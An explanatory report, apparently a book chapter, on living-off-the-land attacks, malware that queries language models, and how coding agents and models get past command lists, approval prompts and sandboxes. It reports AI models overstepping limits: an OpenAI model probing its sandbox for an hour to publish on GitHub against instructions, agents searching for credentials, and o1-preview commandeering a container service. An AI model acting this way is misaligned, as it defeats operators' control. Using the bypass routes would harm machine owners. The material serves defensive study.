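Other kits collected the address of the Wi-Fi router, which reveals roughly where a phone is because companies keep databases of router locations. Android guarded the function that reported this address, but the address was also in a table that any program could read. A kit from the advertising company OpenX tried the guarded function first and read the table only if Android refused. The photo app Shutterfly sent its servers locations taken from users' pictures, though the researchers thought it might not have meant to get around the permission.

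The phone's owner, who is in the operator's position here, believed that refusing a permission kept the data private. The kits' makers knew it did not, probably because several of these routes were ordinary Linux and Unix features older than Android. The phone's settings did not show the leaks, which could be found only by comparing the data that left the phone with what each app had permission to read. That comparison gives a minimum count of leaks, because the apps were tested by random tapping, which rarely gets past a login screen, and the study covered only location and identifiers.

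Google paid Reardon and colleagues a reward for their reports and announced that Android 10 would fix many of the problems. Phones that could not upgrade would stay exposed. The researchers argued that Google should instead treat privacy flaws like security flaws and send fixes to every version it still supported.

*Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) suggests they were right to worry about older phones. The study examined 9,976 apps containing kits that scan for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. As of August 2024, two other kits in these apps still used known holes in old Android versions to read the names of Wi-Fi networks without permission. About 9% of Android devices still had those holes. One kit stored the result under the name "hackedSsid" (an SSID is a network's name), so its programmers evidently knew they were bypassing the permission.

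But most of the data collection that Girish and colleagues saw did not require a hole in the permission system. Android cannot separate an app's permissions from those of the kits inside it, so if a user gives a weather app access to their location, every kit in the app gets access too. Overall, 86% of the apps collected at least one kind of sensitive data.

### How maps go out of date

Each map describes one version of Android. Au and colleagues found that 48 existing functions gained a permission requirement between versions 3.2 and 4.0, and that 56 new functions required one. Hu and colleagues found 956 functions that needed permissions in one part of Android 14 and only 96 in the same part of Android 15, mainly because Google's developers had reorganised the code.

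The meaning of a permission can change as well. Scanning for Bluetooth devices can reveal where a phone is, and Google has repeatedly changed the rules to deal with this:

- Before Android 6, an app needed only a general Bluetooth permission.
- From Android 6 it also needed permission for approximate location.
- From Android 10 it needed permission for precise location.
- Android 12 introduced a separate permission for scanning, and developers can now declare that they won't use the results to work out location.

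A developer who followed a map from Android 9 would therefore request the wrong permissions on Android 12. Such maps were popular nonetheless. People had downloaded PScout's more than 60,000 times before it got its current page at the University of Toronto.

Making a new map after every update is now practical. The map also has to cover the software on the actual device, because manufacturers add their own functions, like the 15 that Felt and colleagues found. A map made from Google's source code alone would miss them.

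## Attackers who use the tools already on the machine

Outsiders mapped Android's permissions, and outsiders also keep public lists of what the tools built into Windows and Unix-like systems can do. Attackers read these lists. Security specialists call it "living off the land" when attackers use legitimate tools already installed on the target instead of bringing their own malicious software.

### Why a built-in tool gets past the checks

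A program that an attacker brings to the machine has to pass several checks. Antivirus software compares it with known malware. Windows and many security products look for a digital signature, which identifies the maker and shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. Some organisations also use an allowlist, which names the permitted programs and blocks all others. A newly written attack program may not resemble known malware, but it normally has no trusted signature and isn't on the allowlist.

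A tool that came with Windows passes all these checks. Microsoft signed it, administrators need it, and it isn't malware. *Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021) reports that some security products explicitly exempt such files. A valid signature identifies the file, but not who is using it or why. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in five countries, describes a common misconception that a legitimate administrative tool is safe for everyone to use.

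Many of these tools are useful to attackers because they are general. A scheduler starts whatever program its user names, so an attacker can have it start malware every morning. Other tools have side effects that few people know about. Barr-Smith and colleagues documented that a Windows tool for changing firewall settings can also load user-supplied code, which then runs inside a Microsoft-signed process. The tool that state-linked malware in their study ran most often tests whether another computer is responding. Malware often runs it against the machine it is already on, just to delay its next action.

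The researchers also tested ten popular antivirus products. Against each one, they used six built-in tools to start a program that gave them remote control of a fully updated Windows 10 machine. The products detected 4 of the 60 attempts. Nine months later, after the researchers had informed the vendors, the products detected 25. When the researchers changed the remote-control program but used the Windows tools exactly as before, 19 of those 25 attempts succeeded. Most of the new rules evidently recognised the test program rather than the technique. Some vendors replied that stricter rules would raise too many false alarms.

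### The public catalogues

The main catalogue for Windows is LOLBAS, a volunteer-run list of binaries (programs in machine code), scripts and libraries. The project's introduction, *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*, sets three conditions for an entry. Microsoft must have signed the file, the file must have an "unexpected" function, and that function must be useful to a sophisticated attacker or a red team (a group that tests an organisation's defences by attacking it with permission). Each entry names its contributor, describes the use and may link to rules for detecting that use. The introduction credits the phrase "living off the land" to Christopher Campbell and Matt Graeber, who used it at DerbyCon, a security conference.

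The current version of LOLBAS dates from June 2018, and its file history shows a new entry as late as December 2025. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at at least 347 programs. Many of the tools are far older than their entries. In 2023 the security company Pentera searched systematically for tools missing from the catalogue and found 12. Barr-Smith's team contributed two more, including the firewall tool.

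GTFOBins is the equivalent for Unix-like systems. It also began in 2018, and its maintainers describe it as a list of programs that can "bypass local security restrictions in misconfigured systems". An entry records what a program can do, such as read a file or start a command shell, and the circumstances in which this works. A text editor, for example, is harmless when it runs with a user's ordinary access. But if an administrator lets a user run the editor with administrator rights to change one settings file, the user can also edit any other file on the machine.

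GTFOBins is widely read. Users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it 13,351 times by June 2026, according to GitPedia's *GTFOBins.github.io*. The joint guidance refers defenders to both catalogues, and to similar lists for macOS and for Windows drivers, but attackers can use the same pages. An AI model has probably learned much of both catalogues in training, though the agent's operator may never have heard of either.

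### How common the practice is

Barr-Smith and colleagues collected 31,805,549 Windows programs, nearly all of them malware, and obtained records of what about half of them did when run. On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware used at least one built-in or similar legitimate tool (5.42% to 12.72%, depending on the collection). The share was 26.26% among malware from state-linked groups and other advanced attackers, and 2.05% among harmless programs.

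In fewer than 2% of the recorded uses, malware relied on a function that the tool's makers had not intended. It mostly used the scheduler to schedule tasks and the settings editor to change settings. LOLBAS generally leaves out such intended uses, so an operator who guarded only against the uses it lists would miss most of what the malware did.

The security company Bitdefender published a much higher figure in 2025. It examined 700,000 security incidents and found that 84% of the high-severity ones involved built-in tools, as Bitdefender's Martin Zugec wrote in The Hacker News. The company did the research while developing a product that restricts these tools, and the article promotes that product. The article doesn't give the number of high-severity incidents.

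The two figures could both be right because they measure different things. Barr-Smith and colleagues counted individual malware files, ran them automatically, and left out attackers who type commands themselves. Some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is being analysed, so 9.41% is probably too low even for files. Bitdefender counted whole incidents and looked at the full chain of commands in each, including those typed by people. A long attack has many more opportunities to involve a built-in tool than a single file does. As a simplified example, if every attack consisted of 19 programs, and each program independently had a 9.41% chance of using a built-in tool, about 85% of attacks would involve at least one such tool.

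### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA and other US agencies published an advisory on the group, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt physical services during a crisis or war.

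Volt Typhoon usually got in through a flaw in a device connected to the internet, such as a firewall. Some of these flaws were zero-days, which the maker did not know about. Once inside, the group logged in with stolen administrator accounts, worked with tools that were already there, and rarely used malware.

Many organisations treat a valid account's use of a trusted tool as ordinary administration. Here, the attackers needed only that combination to copy the databases that held every user's name and scrambled password. In one confirmed case, they reached a system that controlled physical equipment.

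The attackers knew what was possible because they had studied each target. Before breaking in, they learned about its network, its security measures, its technical staff and its users' habits. Once inside, they read the security logs to see who logged in and when. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd. They adjusted and repeated some commands, apparently experimenting. They also deleted selected log entries.

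The joint guidance, published at the same time, explains why defenders miss this kind of activity. It draws on several investigations and on the agencies' own red teams, which defenders rarely detected even though the teams used publicly known techniques. Many organisations had no baseline record of normal activity to compare with. Their default log settings left out important details, and some vendors charged extra for better logs. Security staff often worked apart from the administrators, so they could not tell which commands were routine. Some administrators had also asked for exemptions so that security software would not block their tools.

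The agencies' main advice was to:

- record commands in detail and send the logs to a separate place where an intruder cannot change them;
- establish what each account, tool and automated job normally does, and investigate departures from it;
- choose a small set of administrative tools, and block or raise an alarm on the rest;
- use allowlists, and divide the network so that one stolen account cannot reach everything.

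A baseline and a protected log would probably have exposed Volt Typhoon sooner, because the group could imitate an administrator's working hours but still had to read and copy things that administrators rarely touch. According to the guidance, no method is foolproof. Allowlists are weak if they check only a program's name, as some coding agents' command lists do.

### Why good detectors still raise mostly false alarms

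Suppose a tool runs 500,000 times a day across a large company, and attackers are responsible for 5 of those runs. That total is plausible, since Zugec reports that PowerShell, a Windows tool for running administrative commands, was active on 73% of the machines in Bitdefender's data. Ordinary software often runs PowerShell in the background.

The company buys a detector that catches 99% of malicious runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it catches 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 malicious runs and raises 0.001 × 499,995 ≈ 500 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

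4.95 / (4.95 + 500) ≈ 1%.

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours of work a day. The table shows that catching more of the attacks would barely help, so the company needs fewer false alarms.

| Share of malicious runs caught | Share of harmless runs wrongly flagged | Malicious runs caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
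|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 4.95 | 500 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5.00 | 500 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 4.95 | 50 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 4.95 | 5 | 50% |

The company could also reduce harmless runs by removing the tool from machines that don't need it. If harmless runs fell to 5,000 a day, the original detector would raise about 5 false alarms. Half of its alarms would then be real, provided the attackers still ran the tool 5 times. This is a good reason to follow the agencies' advice to keep only a few administrative tools.

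Real detectors are probably worse than the one in the example. Shoeb and colleagues built a detector called SENTINEL using 7,049 Windows commands, 436 of them malicious. A detector that called everything harmless would be right about 94% of the time on such data, so high accuracy means little. Two older methods scored 98.7% and 99.3% on similar data, but caught only 50% and 58% of 50 commands from the Volt Typhoon campaign.

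SENTINEL caught 94% of those commands, but it also flagged 5 of 50 harmless commands (10%) that used the same tools. At that rate, 500,000 harmless runs a day would produce 50,000 false alarms. In another test, a stricter setting caught 81.8% of the malicious commands and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. That test had only about 1,000 harmless commands, so the 0.1% represents a single false alarm, which is too little data to predict how the detector would do on 500,000 runs.

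### Malware that asks a language model for commands

Volt Typhoon relied on skilled people who knew the tools. Some newer malware gets this knowledge from a language model while running. Google described several examples in November 2025. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Russian military hackers used one of them, PromptSteal, against Ukrainian organisations, and that Ukraine's government had discovered it that July. PromptSteal queries Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model hosted on Hugging Face, for Windows commands that collect information from the computer, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Warns* (2025).

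PromptSteal is harder to recognise from its file alone because the commands are not in the file, and the model may word them differently each time. Dataconomy's *google reveals ai powered malware using llms in real time* (2025) describes another program, QuietVault, which steals passwords and keys using AI command-line tools it finds on the victim's machine. An attacker can therefore use an AI assistant that the owner installed for work.

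Google called this kind of malware "still nascent", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*, and some of the programs did not work well at the time. In September 2026, Cisco's security group Talos described a more ambitious design called CLOSEDQUORUM, which asks up to four commercial models what to do next and takes the action that wins the vote. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) adds that it can continue if one of the services is unavailable. Once an attacker has set it up, it needs no further orders.

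Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, points out that Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack, and that the public sample contains dummy credentials. Neely also notes a weakness in the design, which is that the malware needs an account with each model provider, so the provider may have records of its requests and can refuse them or close the account. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, reports that Talos published CAIRN, a free set of tools for finding malware that uses AI.

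Defenders lose this advantage if the model runs on the victim's own machine, because the malware then needs no account and sends no requests over the internet. In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and Koch (2025) expected attackers to use such local models as they use other built-in tools, and demonstrated how this could work. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) investigated the models that browser makers now ship, which users may not know they have.

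Attackers can also use a model to write malware in advance, without including the model in the malware. In June 2026 the security company Huntress recovered a script that had collected lists of users and computers from a company's network during a real break-in. Its clumsy, over-elaborate style suggested that a language model had written it, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). Because the script was unique, a search for known malware would not have found it, and defenders had to look at what it did.

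### What carries over to AI agents

Technically, a coding agent works much like PromptSteal: a language model supplies commands, and a program runs them with somebody's access. The agent can use the same built-in tools, and its commands pass the same checks because the tools are trusted and the account is valid. It also starts inside the machine, whereas Volt Typhoon had to break in first.

The attackers meant to do harm, but an agent may use the same tools only to finish its task. Suppose an operator has blocked an agent's usual download program to keep it off the internet. The agent needs a missing file, remembers that another installed tool can also fetch files, and uses that one. It has now made the connection the operator wanted to prevent, but a detector trained on attacks might ignore this as routine work because the agent hasn't stolen or hidden anything.

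The operator has some advantages over Volt Typhoon's victims. An agent that is only trying to finish its work has less reason than an intruder to delete logs or imitate an administrator's working hours. The operator knows which account the agent uses and can remove unnecessary tools before the agent starts. The operator can also base alarms on effects, such as any connection to a server that the task does not require, so that they work whether or not the agent meant harm.

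## Command lists and sandboxes for coding agents

Because a coding agent normally inherits its user's access, operators usually combine three limits. The agent asks before it acts, a list names the commands that need no approval, and a sandbox keeps the agent's changes inside the project folder. In July 2026 the security company Pillar reported seven ways around such limits in four popular products. For most of these workarounds, the agent only had to write a file that it was allowed to write.

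### What operators expect from each limit

An approval prompt shows the developer a command or change before the agent carries it out. It helps only if the developer reads the request and understands what it will do on that machine. To get fewer prompts, developers put commands they consider harmless on an allowlist, and the agent runs these without asking. A denylist blocks the commands or operations it names and allows everything else.

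The operating system enforces a sandbox, so the sandbox works even when nobody is paying attention. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask to go further. The sandbox's limits also apply to any program that Codex starts. A company can make these limits compulsory for its staff, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI does this for its own staff.

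| Limit | What an operator may expect | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | A person will stop harmful actions | Whether somebody approved the request |
| Allowlist of commands | Only harmless commands run without approval | Often just the command's name or first few words |
| Denylist | Dangerous operations cannot happen | Whether the operation matches an entry |
| Sandbox around the project folder | Nothing outside the folder can change | What the agent and the programs it starts do directly |

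*Agent Security*, from the documentation for the code editor Cursor, describes the automatic approval settings for its built-in agent as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Cursor's sandbox mainly restricts writing and network access. By default, the agent can read most files outside the project folder without asking, and Cursor's *Run Modes* gives October 2026 as the date for the option to change this. The agent can also rerun a command outside the sandbox if the sandbox made it fail and an automatic reviewer approves.

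The settings can be misleading. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a user reported that an allowlist no longer had any effect. The respondent explained that the list did not apply in that mode and conceded that the settings screen was confusing.

### How closely people review what agents do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet or connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

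People who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about its actions. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review happens after the fact and shows exactly which lines changed. To answer an approval prompt, the developer has to predict an action's effect, often in the middle of other work, and that effect may never appear in the code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have had little to check afterwards.

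Of people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

These are self-reports from volunteers rather than a representative sample, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much scrutiny can be sensible. But the reports are consistent with figures from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently do read some of what it shows them.

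Anthropic also had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers doing real work would probably reject more, because the testers were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. That difference less easily explains why the rate fell over a session.

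Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks each action. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude going beyond what its user wanted. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Cursor made a similar reviewer its recommended default in May 2026, so on many machines a person no longer sees most requests.

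Users' impatience also weakens allowlists. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule for allowing commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which lets an agent do nearly everything the user can. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote in advance stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model.

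Reading the agent's requests more closely would help only partly. A developer has no reason to refuse an edit to a project settings file if they don't know that another program runs commands from that file.

### Pillar's four design errors

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes Pillar's seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity. It groups the findings into four classes.

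Antigravity's sandbox on macOS used a denylist, allowing everything by default and blocking selected operations. Even if such a sandbox stops an agent from starting programs outside it, the agent could still do so through an operating system service that opens programs on request, if nobody thought to block that service. A missing denylist entry can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it because it breaks nothing, whereas a missing allowlist entry usually breaks something, so a developer notices and adds it. An operating system update can also add a service that the developers had never heard of when they wrote the denylist.

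**Project settings that act as code.** Four of the seven findings are of this type. Many project folders contain settings that specify which program the editor starts when someone opens the project. The agent is allowed to write anywhere in the folder, so it can change that setting, and the editor, which runs outside the sandbox, then starts whatever the agent chose. This is the same problem as the nightly job on folder D. Editors' designers created these features when they could assume that a person had written the settings and that colleagues would review them. Cursor now protects several settings files from its agent, but that protection is also a denylist, and one of Pillar's findings was a way around rules that recognised protected settings by their location.

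Codex ran certain commands without asking because their names suggested that they only read files. But a command that displays an old version of a file, for instance, may write a file or start a second program when given other options. To judge a command properly, the reviewer needs its name, its options, the folder and the settings in force. For this reason, Anthropic's automatic reviewer ignores its users' broadest allow rules, though Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

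**Privileged background services outside the sandbox.** Developers' machines often run a container management service with far more access than the agent. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all had sandboxes that refused by default, which is the remedy for the first class, but the agent could still send requests to the service. If the service is allowed to write to the developer's home folder and the agent isn't, the agent can have the service write there, which makes the service a confused deputy.

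In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the sandboxes limited the agent's permissions, and the operators mistook this for a limit on its authority. An operator could have noticed most of these problems by asking which programs outside the sandbox read the files the agent writes, and which services the agent can contact. Ordinary tools for finding security flaws are unlikely to reveal this.

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 published security notices about one agent, OpenClaw, and tested two standard code scanners on 217 of them. The scanners caught 22% and 14%. With rules written for agents, they caught 67% and 75%, but they also raised so many alarms on current code that people would have to sort through them by hand. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent can be unsafe even when every component is correct, as in the folder example.

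### How the vendors replied

| Class | Findings | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Denylists | 1 (Antigravity) | Google accepted the report as valid but judged the flaw hard to exploit |
| Settings that act as code | 4 (three in Cursor, one in Antigravity) | Cursor fixed its three; Google gave the same judgement as above |
| Commands judged by name | 1 (Codex) | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward for a high-severity flaw |
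| Background services | 1 (Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI) | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI paid a reward but classed it as informational; Gemini CLI's team considered it documented |

Pillar has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a product that watches for files passing from an agent to programs outside the sandbox, and in November 2026 it announced that Vanta would acquire it. This is a reason for caution about Pillar's broader claim that agents need a whole new approach to security. The findings look solid, since Cursor and OpenAI fixed five of them and Google praised the quality of both reports it downgraded.

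Google reasoned that an attacker would have to trick the developer, or the developer would have to trust a project containing planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July that Google had patched neither flaw, and gave Pillar's answer that developers trust unfamiliar projects every day. Pillar is right that this is routine, but Google may still be right that a successful attack takes some skill, and Pillar showed that the routes exist, not that attackers use them. However, Google considered only how hard an attack would be for an outsider. An agent trying to finish its task could take the same routes without an outsider tricking anyone.

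The risk from background services depends heavily on settings. Pillar's overview lists the background-service finding as fixed, but Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, reports that only Cursor fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended, but argued that Codex refuses access to such services unless the user explicitly allows it. OpenAI notes elsewhere that Codex also has network access switched off by default. Lisichkin's demonstration appears to have needed only network access to be on, so Lisichkin and OpenAI may be describing different versions. OpenAI's answer is fair for users who keep the defaults, but many will turn on network access for ordinary reasons, such as downloading a library.

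Gemini CLI's team replied that its documentation already covered the risk. If so, the affordance was not strictly undocumented. But an operator who hasn't read the relevant page may still not know about the risk, while the model may well have been trained on that page.

Other researchers have kept finding similar flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reports that the security company Wiz found a way to bypass approval in six products with symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. In November, Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, described flaws in five coding tools through which a malicious web page could steal credentials, read local files or get an agent to switch off its own safeguards.

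### When an outsider steers the agent

Pillar's scenarios start with prompt injection. An outsider plants an instruction in a project's introductory file, a bug report or a software library. The outsider doesn't need to know the machine well, because the agent can find out what the machine permits by looking around and trying things, and can adapt the plan accordingly.

Models have become much better at resisting this. Anthropic paid the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic reviewer on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's equivalent reviewer on and 19.03% without it. The test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The programmer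 Simon Willison, who has long warned about such attacks, wrote "I would love to believe" that Anthropic had solved the problem.

Even taken at face value, zero successes in 720 attempts does not rule out a small risk. If the attempts were independent and the true success rate were 0.4%, all 720 would still fail about one time in eighteen (0.996^720 ≈ 0.056). A rate that low would still matter, because an attacker who planted the same text in a popular library could reach many thousands of agents. The test also repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, which is weaker evidence than 720 different scenarios would be, particularly since real attackers can keep inventing new ones.

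### When the agent takes the route itself

In the second threat, the agent gets around an obstacle on its own to finish its task, without anyone having planted anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clear case involving an internal model built to work unsupervised for very long periods.

OpenAI was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's rules called for public submissions on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox was supposed to block access to GitHub, but the model spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one, and published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and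 used it in theirs.

OpenAI believed that the sandbox prevented outside contact, and earlier models had seemed to confirm this by giving up when they hit the same barrier. But their failures showed only that they had stopped trying. The new model learned by trial what was possible. An alarm on repeated refusals could catch an hour of attempts to get past a barrier, if a person or program is monitoring it. In another session, the same model worked around a scanner that had blocked its use of a credential, and openly described this in its comments to the user.

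OpenAI paused the model's use and built a monitor that tracks a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low-severity. Checking one step at a time is weak here because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

Anthropic's internal records contain smaller examples. In one, an agent that got an error when logging in to a service began searching the machine for other credentials. In another, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. Anthropic calls this pattern overeagerness, meaning that the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would have approved. Anthropic distinguishes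 it from honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is temporary, and from a model pursuing its own goal. Anthropic had not seen a model do the latter in practice when it described the reviewer.

Planted instructions and an overeager agent can lead to the same action through the same gap, but some defences work against only one of them. Screening what the agent reads for planted instructions won't stop an overeager agent, and neither will avoiding unfamiliar projects. A tighter sandbox helps against both, and so does a reviewer that judges the action regardless of what prompted it. OpenAI keeps its reviewer separate from the working agent because training a model to complete tasks pushes it towards treating an approval boundary as another obstacle.

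A developer who rejects a command may mean that the agent should abandon the whole approach, but the agent may take the rejection as a reason to try another way. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it hands control back to the user. Salerno and colleagues conclude from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that tools should let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

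## Tests of whether containers and virtual machines hold

Most of the routes in Pillar's report went around a sandbox that otherwise worked. Other researchers have tested whether a model can break through the sandbox itself. In 2026 one model got out of a container in every scenario of the main public test, and another broke out of an ordinary, fully updated virtual machine. In nearly all these tests somebody had told the model to escape, so the results tell us much less about what models would do unasked than about what they can do.

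### A broken test in 2024

OpenAI came across an early case by accident while testing o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a secret text called the flag. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes an attempt in which a bug kept the container holding the vulnerable system from starting. The model searched the network for the container and found a container management service that a configuration mistake had made reachable on the virtual machine hosting the test. After briefly trying to repair the broken container, the model used the service to start a modified copy and read the flag.

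OpenAI's staff evidently did not know that the service was reachable, though they could have found out by scanning their own network from the model's position. The mistake did little harm because they had designed the test system so that its security did not depend on the container or the virtual machine. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and typical of system administration, but also saw elements of power seeking in it, since the model gathered extra access when its goal proved impossible. The updated *o1 system card* (December 2024) reports no such shortcuts by the final o1 on its cybersecurity tasks.

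### Eighteen ways out of a container

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures this ability systematically. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, describe its 18 scenarios. In each one, the model can run commands inside a container and succeeds if it reads a flag stored outside. It knows that it has to escape, but not which weakness the researchers have included. The scenarios cover three layers:

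- **Orchestration (4 scenarios).** This software manages containers across many machines. A typical weakness is an account with too many rights.
- **Runtime (8 scenarios).** This software creates and runs each container. Weaknesses include excessive privileges and an exposed management service like the one that o1-preview found.
- **Kernel (6 scenarios).** A flaw in the shared kernel or a careless setting can let a program out.

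To keep the test safe, the researchers ran every container inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses and put the flag in that machine. A model that escaped the container was therefore still inside the virtual machine.

A security specialist rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need, and two other specialists gave similar ratings. Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had five attempts at every scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

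| Difficulty | Scenarios | Estimated time for a professional | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | Nearly every attempt |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of attempts |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | None |

The entry for the easiest scenarios follows from the other figures. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of its attempts, or about 44 of 90. Fourteen of those successes came in the level 3 scenarios and none in the hardest, which leaves 30 successes in 30 attempts at the easiest six. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts overall, while two smaller models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded in 18% and 16%.

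GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent, but the low score may partly reflect reluctance. In their records, GPT-5.2 stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and in about 46% of its attempts it used refusal language partway through. An operator should therefore not treat the score as the limit of what the model could do.

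The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. A longer test may therefore find a weakness that a short one misses. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so they are cheap to repeat.

The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 after telling them what the weakness was. With small budgets, this hint sharply improved both models' results. With larger budgets, it still roughly doubled the number of hard tasks Opus 4.5 solved, but it helped GPT-5 little. So finding the weakness was a large part of the work, at least early on, and an agent that already knows the machine's weak points can skip that step.

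AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful escape used a weakness that was already public. Operators could therefore have prevented these escapes with careful configuration and timely updates. The result provides little evidence about whether the models could find new flaws, because the researchers built every public scenario around a known one.

During development, the models found four escape routes that the designers had not intended. In two cases, they logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with its software's default credentials. One model recalled that a standard key existed and where to download it. In the other two cases, they exploited a different known flaw in the same outdated kernel. Although the designers had chosen each machine's weakness, they did not know everything the machine allowed. They discovered the extra routes by reading the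 records of successful escapes, which an operator can do only if the agent's actions are logged.

### What newer models did

Within two months of the first results, Marchand and colleagues had tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 scenarios at least once. The paper gives 56% for Opus 4.5 in this comparison, which probably means the model solved 10 of the 18 at least once. Some of the improvement may come from the larger budget.

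The longer attempts also sometimes failed in a new way, when models crashed their own sandbox while attacking it and could then do nothing more.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

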